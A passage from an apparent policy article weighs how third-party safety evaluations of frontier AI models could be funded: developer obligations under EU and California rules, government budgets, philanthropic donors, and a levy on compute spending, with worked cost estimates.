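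Existing rules assign some of the cost to developers. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. They also agree to give evaluators free access to those models once the models are on the market. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require developers to use them.

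Governments don't depend on developers' goodwill for their income, and they can enforce requests for access if a legislature gives them the power. But their funding is slow. A finance ministry that sets an institute's budget a year in advance will base it on tasks one-seventh as long as those the institute will need, so the budget will be too small when it arrives. Political priorities also change. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, a policy that gives little reason to enlarge CAISI.

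Philanthropic donors pay for METR's staff. They can move faster than a ministry and don't need a law first, but they can stop giving just as quickly. METR published its appeal for 2026 in late 2025, and it still had to find, hire and train people after the money came in. A donor whose wealth is in AI companies' shares may have an interest in the outcome of the evaluations. Evaluators can reduce this problem by disclosing their large donors and those donors' stakes in AI companies.

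*A levy* would make developers pay without letting them choose who tests them. There are precedents in other industries, such as the fees that Congress first allowed the US Food and Drug Administration to charge drugmakers in 1992 for reviewing their products. The main drawback is delay, since a legislature has to pass the levy and companies will argue about what it applies to. A regulator funded by fees may also become reluctant to slow the industry that pays them. Donated computing, which the AI Futures Project would count towards a minimum safety share, could cover an evaluator's tokens but not its readers' pay.

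A levy on compute spending would grow with the industry, unlike a fixed grant. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's current spending would raise about $4 million a year, enough to cover the $2.8 million cost of checking 13 launches. If that spending quadrupled, the levy would raise $15.8 million, but the checks would cost $19.5 million. Lawmakers could set a higher rate from the start or tie the levy to the measured cost of a standard check. A 0.1% levy would raise $39.5 million in the first year, and the institute could use the surplus to build tasks for the models it expects to test the following year.
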